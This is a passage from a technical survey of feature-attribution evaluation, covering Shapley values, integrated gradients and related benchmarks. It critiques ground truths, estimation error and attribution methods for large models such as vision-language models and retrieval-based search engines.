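$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac23, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2 \, d\alpha = \tfrac13$$

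These scores are the exact Aumann-Shapley values, so they contain no error. The Shapley value depends on the function only at the four points where each feature is fully present or fully absent, and at those points $x_1^2 x_2$ equals $x_1 x_2$. If the exponent were 99 instead of 2, the Shapley values would still be 1/2 each, but integrated gradients would give 0.99 and 0.01. Liu and colleagues, who developed Shapley Integrated Gradients, describe the straight path as a shortcut that can make individual attributions inaccurate, but this is true only if the Shapley value is the target.

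When a method's target differs from the Shapley values, computing that target more accurately can increase the method's error against them. If we approximate the integrals above with two points, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the path, the scores are 0.625 and 0.3125. Their mean squared error against the Shapley values is 0.025, compared with 0.028 for the exact integrals. A test that reported only this error would rank the two-point approximation above the exact calculation.

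A method's output can differ from the exact Shapley values because of estimation error or because the method targets a different quantity. To separate the two, we can also compute the method's own target, exactly or with far more computation than usual, and compare it with the exact Shapley values.

SHAP's correlation of 0.81 in XAI-Bench may partly reflect a difference in definition, because Liu and colleagues compared a marginal method with conditional reference values. The function $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, with an unused third feature, illustrates how much this difference can matter. The features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, as in the benchmark.

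| Input | Exact marginal values | Exact conditional values | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | 1.42, 1.00, 0.58 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | −0.81, 1.19, 0.61 | 0.73 |

A marginal method with no estimation error would therefore score 0.73 on one of these inputs, which is below SHAP's benchmark average of 0.81. It would score 1.00 on the other, even though the two rules disagree about whether the unused feature should get credit. SHAP's average reflects both this difference between the rules and any estimation error, and we can't tell from the published score how much each contributes. The XAI-Bench library can also calculate its metrics with marginal removal, and five features have only 32 coalitions, so it would be easy to report SHAP's agreement with both sets of exact values.

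Cai and colleagues describe similar mismatches in tests without exact values. Most attribution methods measure contributions relative to a baseline, so a test that replaces removed features with anything other than that baseline can be biased against them. The sign of a feature's contribution can also depend on whether the method explains a class's raw score or its probability. Suppose two classes have equal raw scores, and a feature then adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The feature contributes +1 to the first class's raw score but lowers that class's probability from 0.50 to 0.12, so a method that explains the raw score and one that explains the probability may give it opposite signs and both be right.

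### Circular ground truths

Methods that estimate Shapley values have an advantage when Shapley values are the ground truth. This is fine for testing how well they estimate, but it gives little evidence about whether their explanations are better than those of integrated gradients, because we could reverse the result by taking Aumann-Shapley values as the ground truth instead. On $x_1^2 x_2$, integrated gradients would then have no error, and the exact Shapley values would have a mean squared error of 0.028.

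A recent benchmark has a milder version of this problem with gradients. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a variant of input times gradient that first multiplies the gradient by a matrix. If $g_i$ is the network's gradient on training example $i$, the matrix is the average of $g_i g_i^{\top}$ over the training data, restricted to its strongest directions. Multiplying by it amplifies directions in which the output often changes and removes those in which it rarely does.

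Katakam tested the method on three synthetic tasks with 20 features and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score once noise is added. In the linear task, a feature's true attribution is its weight times its deviation from the mean, which is also its marginal Shapley value. In the other two tasks, the true attribution is the input times the formula's gradient.

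The choice of ground truth matters for curved functions. For example, one class score is $\sin x_0 + x_1^2$. At $x_0 = \pi/2$ and $x_1 = 1$, the slope of the sine is zero, so input times gradient gives 0 to $x_0$ and 2 to $x_1$. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1 and 1. A method that returned these exact values would score lower on the benchmark than one that matched input times gradient. The table shows the average Spearman correlations with the benchmark's ground truth.

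| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

Plain input times gradient came fourth of five on both of the last two tasks, where it should have done well if circularity alone explained the results. The filter must therefore account for much of AGOP-IxG's lead.

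It is less clear that the filter makes the explanations more faithful to the network. The ground truth comes from the formula, while the methods explain a network trained on noisy labels. On the nonlinear tasks, the network classified all of its training data correctly but only about 85% of the test data, so it had probably memorised some of the noise, perhaps by using features that aren't in the formula. If so, a correct explanation of the network would give those features some credit. The filter could remove that credit and move the scores closer to the formula but further from what the network does. Katakam leaves out misclassified inputs because the network may have relied on different features there, but the network can also do this when its prediction is right.

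The correlations also understate how well the methods did. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a true attribution of exactly zero. A method that gives them slightly different nonzero scores can't get a Spearman correlation above 0.76, even if it ranks the five useful features perfectly. When only three features have a nonzero true attribution, as for most of the class scores in the other tasks, the limit is 0.62. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is therefore close to the best such a method could achieve. But Katakam drops the signs and rescales the scores to add up to 1 before comparing them, so a method with every sign reversed would have done just as well.

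Katakam used ROAR to compare the five methods on two real datasets, and they scored almost the same. AGOP-IxG came last on one and third on the other. Its clearest advantage is speed. It took at most a tenth of a second per dataset, while SHAP took 33 seconds.

### Duplicates, products and recourse

So far we have treated the exact Shapley value as the right answer once the game is fixed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value is a poor general measure of feature importance. They call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a catch-22, but their other objections would remain even if everyone agreed on a removal rule.

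Duplicating a feature can change the Shapley values even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose $f = x_A x_B$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and both equal 1 in the input we explain. Each gets 1/2. Now add a third feature, C, which always equals B, and use conditional removal. Knowing A and either B or C is enough to determine the output, so A's Shapley value rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. A now looks more important, and B and C together look less important than B did alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree in this way if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a perfect proxy for it.

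They say that asymmetric Shapley values solve this problem when C is a known effect of B. C can then join only after B, which leaves the orders ABC, BAC and BCA. C gets zero, but A contributes the whole output in two of the three orders, so it still gets 2/3 if they have equal weight. For A and B to get their original 1/2 each, C would have to join after A as well.

It isn't obvious that 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are the wrong values. Kumar and colleagues give another example, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. They argue that people would rather hear about the temperature, which is necessary, than about either mutation, and that dividing the result among the three causes conflicts with this preference. But for a beetle with both mutations, the game is the same as the one with the duplicate. The temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation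 gets 1/6, so the Shapley values do favour the necessary cause. However, the values can't show that either mutation alone would have been enough. Before computing anything, we have to decide whether two interchangeable players are separate causes or one cause recorded twice.

Duplicate features also limit what any ranking can do across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a computer-checked proof in Lean, that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly related. Equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated group. If one model uses B and another uses C, a faithful ranking must put B above C for the first and C above B for the second, but a stable ranking must keep the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves some pairs unranked. A method can still be tested on one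 fixed model, but exact values for that model may not carry over to a retrained copy.

Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. Without it, we could give every player with no effect a score of zero and divide the payoff equally among the rest. In the earlier capital forecast, this would credit the two investments with \$57,500 each instead of \$105,000 and \$10,000. They therefore accept that linearity is necessary for sensible scores on an additive model. But they object that the Shapley value also divides the output equally when the model is a product of independent features with mean 0. If the features are 100, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3.

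This is a reasonable way to divide credit, since the output is zero if any one of the three features is missing, and doubling any of them doubles it. But it's much less helpful for deciding which feature to change. Adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 0.1%, and you can't see this difference from the three equal scores.

Their strongest example has only one feature. Let $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. That output is the maximum, and moving to $x = 2$ would lower it to 1, even though the large positive Shapley value suggests that a higher $x$ would help.

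One reply, which Kumar and colleagues take from Merrick and Taly, is to compare the person with someone who got the desired outcome instead of with the average. This makes the question clearer, but with several features it still doesn't show the person what to change, because the effect of changing one feature to the other person's value is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages.

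Some of the evidence Kumar and colleagues cite is about users rather than mathematics. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. This is a good reason to test explanations on people, but probably not a reason to prefer another attribution method. Kumar and colleagues say many of their criticisms apply more widely.

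### Irrelevant features with credit

Huang and Marques-Silva challenge Shapley values more directly, using models small enough to check completely. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it. They searched Boolean functions of three and four variables for cases where exact Shapley values disagree with relevance. All inputs were equally likely, so marginal and conditional removal gave the same Shapley values.

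One of their examples is a classifier that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. The table gives the exact Shapley values for two inputs, along with those from a repaired game described below.

| Input | Output | Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | $x_1$ | Yes | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| | | $x_2$ | Yes | −3/8 | 1/2 |
| | | $x_3$ | No | 1/8 | 0 |
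| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | $x_1$ | Yes | 0 | 1/6 |
| | | $x_2$ | Yes | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| | | $x_3$ | Yes | 1/8 | 1/6 |

On the input (1, 0, 1), the first two features guarantee an output of 0, so $x_3$ has no effect. It still gets a score of 1/8 because some coalitions don't include $x_1$. Without $x_1$, we don't know which feature the classifier will use, so learning that $x_3 = 1$ makes an output of 1 more likely. The score correctly describes average outputs, but it would mislead someone who took it as a reason for this prediction.

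The zero for $x_1$ on the second input instead comes from contributions that cancel. If we already know that $x_2 = 1$, learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If we know only that $x_3 = 1$, the same information lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2, because the classifier will now ignore $x_3$. The nullity axiom allows this, because it doesn't imply that a player with a value of zero has no effect.

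Some functions of four variables have worse problems, including an irrelevant feature with a larger score than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that with four or more variables, an irrelevant feature can have the largest score.

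*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the flaw to the characteristic function, which is more convincing because the repair keeps Shapley's formula. We can write the new function in *The Explanation Game* (2025) as $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise, so a feature gets credit when adding it makes a set sufficient.

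Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. A feature therefore gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, which is one of the properties that *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires of any repaired game. The paper also requires the scores to work for classes without numerical values. For the input (1, 1, 1), the repaired game is the same as in the beetle example, with $x_2$ in the role of temperature.

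The repair also has drawbacks. Its scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and it gives no credit for making a prediction very likely but not certain. If an extreme value of any one feature could overturn a loan model's decision, only the full set of $n$ features guarantees the outcome, so each gets $1/n$ however much it affected the decision. This could easily happen in a neural network with many continuous inputs.

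The repaired scores can also be much harder to compute. Deciding whether a feature is relevant in a deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuit is NP-complete, and a repaired score would give the answer. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such scores for these circuits unless P = NP, although such an algorithm can exist for ordinary Shapley values.

These examples show that exact Shapley values of the average output are the wrong reference for testing which features guarantee a prediction, but not that the values divide the output incorrectly. A benchmark could report both columns of the table, since both can be calculated from the same truth table.

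### Attributions and small changes to the input

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of cancer trials, researchers treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this as an example of an inference that can fail, and proves that for a rich class of models such inferences may be no better than guessing.

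The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom, and linear. Linear here means that a feature's score in an additive model depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

With one feature, completeness alone determines the score. In the four models below, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so the attribution is $f(1) - f(0)$.

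| Model | Attribution | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | −1 |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $-x$ up to 0.5, then $x - 1$ | 0 | 1 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of one, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. The last model has an attribution of zero but responds to $x$ as strongly as the first. This works because the attribution depends on the baseline, and we can change the function between the baseline and the input without changing its behaviour near the input. With more features, we can use a model that ignores all but one of them. Linearity and completeness then give that feature the whole difference in output.

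The general theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline's values lie outside the neighbourhood being studied. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it, which is true of reasonably large ReLU networks. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour while the feature's attribution equals that number.

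It follows that no rule based on the attribution can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of detecting a behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity its lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any model with the alternative. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the rule has no better guarantee than a coin flip.

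Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, which answers the objection that these counterexamples are a worst case that trained networks may not resemble. They consider the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline on which $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1. The attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, suppose $n = 2$, $a = 1$, and on the baseline $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.75. The model's output at $x = 1$ is 0 and its average output on the baseline is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75, although the slope is +1.

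They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each of 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random on images.

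The tabular results are good evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The image results for SHAP are harder to interpret. The test was about single pixels, but the software estimated SHAP values by hiding blocks of pixels, so estimation error may partly explain these results.

The theorem has limits. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its local behaviour exactly, and knowing that a model is close to linear would also help. The theorem doesn't cover binary features, because they have no small neighbourhood. If a model has a single binary feature and the baseline is the feature's other value, the attribution is exactly the effect of switching it. The theorem also doesn't show that Shapley values divide the output incorrectly, since even a correct division doesn't include the slope.

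For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model. Their test for sensitivity to one feature draws $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ and looks for a change in the output. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and we want to detect changes of at least $\varepsilon$, the test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

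$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Five runs give a sensitivity of 92% when $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features we change together, and is estimated at about 20,000 for ten features. The gradient is enough in an infinitesimal neighbourhood.

The same approach gives better reference values when a benchmark is meant to test advice about actions. In a grid world, we can move the agent to the next row and record how its action probabilities and expected return change. An attribution method could match the exact Shapley values perfectly and still predict these changes badly, so we have to test those predictions separately.

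## From small environments to large networks

Researchers usually test attribution methods on small models to learn about large ones. They may trust a method on a large network if it passes the small test and distrust it if it fails, but both inferences need premises that the test doesn't provide.

### When a method fails the small test

The argument from failure has two premises and a conclusion:

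1. The method gave wrong attributions for a small model.
2. Whatever caused the errors is also present in the large network.
3. Therefore, the method will probably give wrong attributions there too.

The first premise is false if the test used an unsuitable reference. For example, exact Shapley values would fail the cancellation test in XAI-Units because that test takes its reference scores from a single joining order. Whether the second premise holds depends on the cause of the failure. Input times gradient goes wrong where a function has flattened out, and large networks can have flat regions too, so this failure may well carry over. A mistake in the Captum library's code caused its faulty DeepLIFT scores, so they are little evidence against other versions of DeepLIFT.

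Zhang and colleagues, who set the weights of an image classifier by hand, avoid the second premise by testing a broader claim. They call an attribution method $\mathcal{A}$ faithful for a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ if its score $M$ on the dataset $D$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$ for every model in the class:

$$M(\mathcal{A}(f, D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

A single failure on any model in the class refutes this claim, whatever the cause. This is a fair test of a method whose developers say it works on any convolutional network. But someone who wants to explain one particular network only needs a method that works on that network.

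The team also looked for the same faults in VGG16, a classifier trained on photographs. DeepSHAP gave both positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, as it had in the hand-built network. This suggests that the faults have the same cause in both networks, but the evidence from VGG16 is weaker because nobody knows the correct signs for the photographs.

### When a method passes

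The argument from success needs more:

1. The method gave accurate attributions for a small model.
2. On the large network, its target still answers the user's question.
3. Its estimation error there is small compared with the attributions themselves.
4. Therefore, its attributions for the large network are accurate enough to use.

A method can pass a small test perfectly and then fail for a reason the test could not reveal. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies a sliding-window method for explaining language models' answers. The method computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring features at a time, keeping all features outside the window present, and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. With a window of three, it gives exact Shapley values for a prompt with three features. For a prompt with ten features, it needs at most 64 coalition evaluations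 instead of 1,024.

Suppose the first and last of the ten features contain the same fact, either one is enough for the answer, and nothing else matters. Each then has a Shapley value of 1/2. No window contains both, so the sliding-window method always tests each with the other present and gives both zero.

Naudot and colleagues use a four-feature example to prove that the window scores need not add up to the right total. The example mistakenly leaves out the features outside the window, which their algorithm keeps. The corrected scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25 instead of 2, so the conclusion still holds.

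When Beechey and Şimşek moved from small Mastermind games to ones with up to 36 features, they could check that training had converged but not that the attributions were accurate. Even accurate Shapley values may not answer the user's question, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they can be useless for predicting the effect of a small change.

### More players and smaller values

As the number of players grows, the Shapley values shrink and a fixed number of model runs covers a smaller share of the coalitions. The shrinking values are the bigger problem, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size, as in an opinion poll, rather than on the share of coalitions it covers.

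Consider a vote among $n$ players in which the output switches from 0 to 1 once half of them have joined. Exactly one player causes the switch in any joining order, so each player has a Shapley value of $1/n$. Suppose we sample random orders and run the model once each time a player joins, with a budget of 20,000 runs.

| Players | Orders sampled | Exact value | Standard error | Error as a share of the value |
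|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 14% |
| 200 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 141% |

The mean squared error is almost the same in both games, so a benchmark that reports only this measure would show no decline. But the scores for 200 players are useless for estimating how much any one player matters. An additive model would not have this problem.

Large inputs also contain more redundancy. If any one of 100 pixels is enough for a network to recognise an object, each has a Shapley value of 1/100, and removing any one of them has no effect. A heatmap of exact values would be faint throughout that region, although it determines the output. This can hardly happen in a grid world where the only features are the row and column.

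### Interactions among many players

Some methods score groups of players as well as individuals. The interaction of players $i$ and $j$ in the presence of coalition $T$ is what they add together beyond what each adds alone:

$$v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

A Shapley interaction averages this over coalitions. Sixty players have 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, so there is much more to estimate.

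Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce a method called ProxySHAP, which fits a tree-based model $\hat v$ to the sampled coalition values and computes the interactions of that model exactly. An optional second step estimates what the trees missed. This works because interactions are linear in the game:

$$\phi(v) = \phi(\hat v) + \phi(v - \hat v)$$

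The correction reliably improved estimates for individual Shapley values. For pairs, it helped substantially in small games when the budget was large enough, but the benefit shrank as the number of players grew, and in some larger games it made the estimates worse. For groups of three or more, it could make the estimates worse even in medium-sized games.

The reason is sampling noise. With $n$ players and $m$ sampled coalitions, the team's bound on the variance of this kind of estimate is proportional to $\log n / m$ for single players but $n^{k-1}/m$ for groups of $k \ge 2$. Going from 10 players to 60 with the same $m$ therefore multiplies the bound for groups of three by 36. The team recommends the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players.

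In this case, a ranking from small games is misleading about large ones. Someone who compared the two versions only on small games would have rejected the uncorrected one, which can be better on large games.

Rankings also change between games of similar size. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) used *shapiq*, a software library for Shapley values and interactions, to compare estimators on 100 benchmark games from 11 applications. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP did best at explaining individual predictions, while methods that group coalitions by size did best at valuing training data, where a larger coalition means more data and usually a better model.

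The team found that regression methods lost accuracy when interactions among many players dominated the game, and illustrated this with ten games. A small game is therefore a better guide to a large one if both come from the same application and have similar interactions. These two comparisons vary both the number of players and the application, so they don't show whether a ranking would stay the same if only the network's size changed.

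### Inputs with pieces missing

Conditional removal is easy in a small grid world, but nobody can list all the photographs that match half of a given photograph. Researchers therefore have to mask the other half, and the mask itself may change the network's output.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared six ways to do this in models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes give the answer that the text alone suggests, such as calling a banana yellow when the picture shows another colour. The study's bias score, LPB, is higher when the question moves the model towards its text-only answer and lower when the image moves it away.

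For one model, they removed the whole image with each method and measured how far the model's answer was from the one it gives without an image, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They averaged this bias score over 100 questions for each method.

| Removal method for image tokens | Distance from text-only answer | Average bias score |
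|---|---|---|
| Block attention to them | 0.37 | −0.330 |
| Replace with average token | 1.38 | −0.608 |
| Replace with padding token | 1.45 | −0.439 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.570 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | −0.363 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.426 |

The ranking of the questions by bias score was nearly the same for every method, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 between attention blocking and the others. The scores themselves changed a lot, and their average nearly doubled between the first two rows.

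The distances are a sensible argument for blocking attention if "absent" means that the model has no image at all. They don't show that the model behaves normally when half of an image is missing, as it is for most coalitions. A blurred image unsurprisingly does badly on this test, since it still contains some information about the picture.

### Transformers that run a known program

One way to make a small test more like a language model is to use a transformer that runs a known program, since most language models are transformers. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, contains small transformers trained to follow known programs internally, so their weights are more like those of an ordinary trained network. Both projects are mainly for testing methods that look for mechanisms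 inside a network, but they could also help test feature attribution. For example, if the program never reads a token, a method that removes tokens by replacing them with a baseline should give that token a score of zero.

Knowing the program still doesn't determine the other scores. Suppose a compiled transformer outputs the share of tokens that are the letter x, and the input is x, x, o, o. The output is 1/2. We could remove a token by replacing it with an o, or by blocking attention to it so that the program counts only the tokens that remain. If the output is 0 when no tokens remain, the exact Shapley values are:

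| Removal rule | Each x | Each o |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with o | 0.25 | 0 |
| Block attention | 0.43 | −0.18 |

Under the second rule, an o gets a negative score because it lowers the share of x. Both rows add up to 1/2, and both are correct.

Compiled transformers are good for checking that attribution code handles attention properly, because short inputs have few coalitions and we can work out each output by hand. They are less useful for studying masked inputs, because a trained network may not behave as predictably as a compiled program can when tokens are missing.

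### Exact values for a large model

The number of coalitions depends on the number of players and not on the size of the network. We can therefore compute exact values for a very large model if we divide its input into a few documents, paragraphs or image regions. In the vision-language study, 1,500 runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, took 23 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, exact values for a single input would take:

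| Players | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 second |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 17 minutes |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 6 days |
| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 570 million years |

The smallest useful game has two players. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used the question and the image as players when they fine-tuned models to rely less on text. Let $p_{\text{text}}$ be the model's answer probabilities from the text alone and $p_S$ its probabilities when only the players in $S$ are present. The payoff is

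$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\emptyset) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

so it is positive when the players in $S$ move the model closer to its text-only answer. Suppose the payoff is 0.4 with the question alone, −0.2 with the image alone and −0.1 with both. The question's Shapley value is then $\tfrac12(0.4 - 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.25$ and the image's is −0.35.

Computing these values took four model runs per example. The team added a penalty based on them to the training objective for eight models. Accuracy on a separate benchmark averaged 4.5 percentage points higher than with the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved. This shows that the two-player values were useful for training, but the experiment didn't test how credit should be divided among individual words or image regions.

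Grouping players changes the game. In the beetle example, the temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each of the two mutations has 1/6. If we merge the mutations into one player, that player and the temperature each get 1/2, although the mutations' separate values add up to only 1/3. We therefore can't test token scores by adding them up within each paragraph and comparing the totals with exact paragraph values. A method that works with coalitions, such as KernelSHAP, should use the same paragraphs as its players.

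An exact test with ten paragraphs is a good way to find out whether a method works on a particular large model, but it doesn't measure how large the estimation error would be with a thousand tokens. Researchers could study that error separately by giving the method a smaller share of the coalitions and measuring how quickly the error grows.

The shapiq library makes such experiments easier by storing the payoff of every coalition for games with up to 16 players. It offers exact values for 2,042 configurations of its benchmark games. Anyone can test a new estimator by looking up payoffs in a file instead of running the original model. The files contain only payoffs, so they can't be used to test integrated gradients or other methods that need access to the network.

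For larger games, Muschalik and colleagues use models whose Shapley values can be computed with exact formulas, such as tree ensembles. Thies and colleagues do the same and use enumeration only for games with up to 25 players. They point out that testing on tree models may favour their own tree-based method, so they also include other models, such as language models and vision transformers.

There were no exact values for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, because its games had 60 to 72 players. Insertion and deletion tests were used instead. On these tests, the correction step made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long without improving the results. The tests have the weaknesses described earlier, so the evidence is less direct for large games.

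### Six documents and a search engine

A search engine that writes its own answers is well suited to exact Shapley computation because it often relies on only a few documents. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want to pay publishers according to how much their documents contribute to an answer. Their reference method, FullShapley, treats six documents as players. For each of the 64 coalitions, a language model answers the question using only the documents in that coalition, and another call to the same model scores the answer from 0 to 1.

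MaxShapley, which they published in December 2025, avoids these repeated answers. A language model divides the displayed answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. If $s_{ij}$ is the support of document $i$ for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the point's weight, the payoff is

$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij}$$

Only the best supporting document counts for each point, so a quick formula gives the exact Shapley values. If three documents support a point with scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, all three split the first 0.3 equally, the second and third split the next 0.4 equally, and the third gets the last 0.3. Their Shapley values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

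The team tested both methods on about 100 questions from each of three datasets. Two people had labelled the relevant documents, and the team compared these with the highest-scoring documents using the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. On the MuSiQUE dataset, MaxShapley reached 0.88 with 5.4% of the text processing that FullShapley needed. KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as much as MaxShapley for a similar result, which is at least 81% of what FullShapley needed. With six documents, there is therefore little reason to sample instead of doing the full calculation.

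Agreement with the full Shapley values was less impressive. The team used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. By the thresholds they adopted, agreement was strong on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE (at least 0.49) and moderate on MS MARCO (at least 0.26). Before comparing, they set scores below 0.05 to zero for every method except MaxShapley, so that tiny differences between irrelevant documents would not count as a ranking. In one test, this step raised the correlation by 0.113.

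Given the support scores, MaxShapley's values are exact for its own payoff. It disagrees with FullShapley mainly because the two methods use different payoffs, so more samples would not make their values agree.

On HotPotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than FullShapley, even though FullShapley saw the correct answer when the dataset supplied one. Patel and colleagues suggest that this happened because whole answers were scored inconsistently. This is plausible, but the labels also favour MaxShapley. The annotators judged whether each document was relevant, which is close to what MaxShapley measures for each key point. FullShapley measures how much a document improves the answer, and a relevant document may not improve it at all if the model can answer without it. The result is a good reason to use MaxShapley for finding supporting documents, but it doesn't show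 that the full Shapley values describe the search model incorrectly.

When two documents contain the same evidence, removing one document at a time can give neither any credit. On HotPotQA, removing whole documents this way gave a Jaccard index of 0.52. Removing single sentences instead and averaging the effects within each document reduced the index to 0.26 and increased the amount of text processed from about 15,000 to 50,000 tokens. Redundancy between sentences could explain part of the fall, but averaging also lowers the score of a long document with one crucial sentence.

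Results on an easy sample didn't fully carry over to harder questions either. Most of the annotated MuSiQUE questions needed two reasoning steps. MaxShapley's average overlap was lower on the full set of 2,417 questions, which need up to five steps, but was still above 0.70.

### Payoffs that change between runs

A language model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt, so a coalition's payoff changes from run to run. Naudot and colleagues show that this can break the efficiency axiom. In the Shapley formula, the payoff of an intermediate coalition appears with a plus sign for some players and a minus sign for others. When the players' Shapley values are added up, these terms cancel only if the payoff is the same each time.

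Their remedy is to run each coalition once, store the result, and use it wherever the coalition appears. This also reduces the number of model runs from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$. The scores then add up correctly, but each score is as noisy as before. A single player's formula uses every coalition exactly once, so storing the results doesn't change the variance of that player's score. If each payoff has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with or without storage the standard deviation of a Shapley value is

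$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}}$$

The noise is $0.38\sigma$ with 6 players and $0.22\sigma$ with 10. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the players divide a total of 1, the average value is 0.17 with 6 players and 0.10 with 10, so the noise is a little over a fifth of the average in both cases. Enumerating every coalition doesn't remove this error. Averaging 25 runs per coalition would reduce it to about 4% of the average value, and storing those averages would also keep the total correct.

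The same problem affects the experiments in *llmSHAP*. The team asked GPT-4.1 mini, at a low-randomness setting, to name a disease from 4 to 10 symptoms. The symptoms were the players, and the payoff was the similarity in meaning between the model's answer for a coalition and its original answer. The team compared faster methods with a "gold standard" that ran the model again each time a coalition appeared in the formula.

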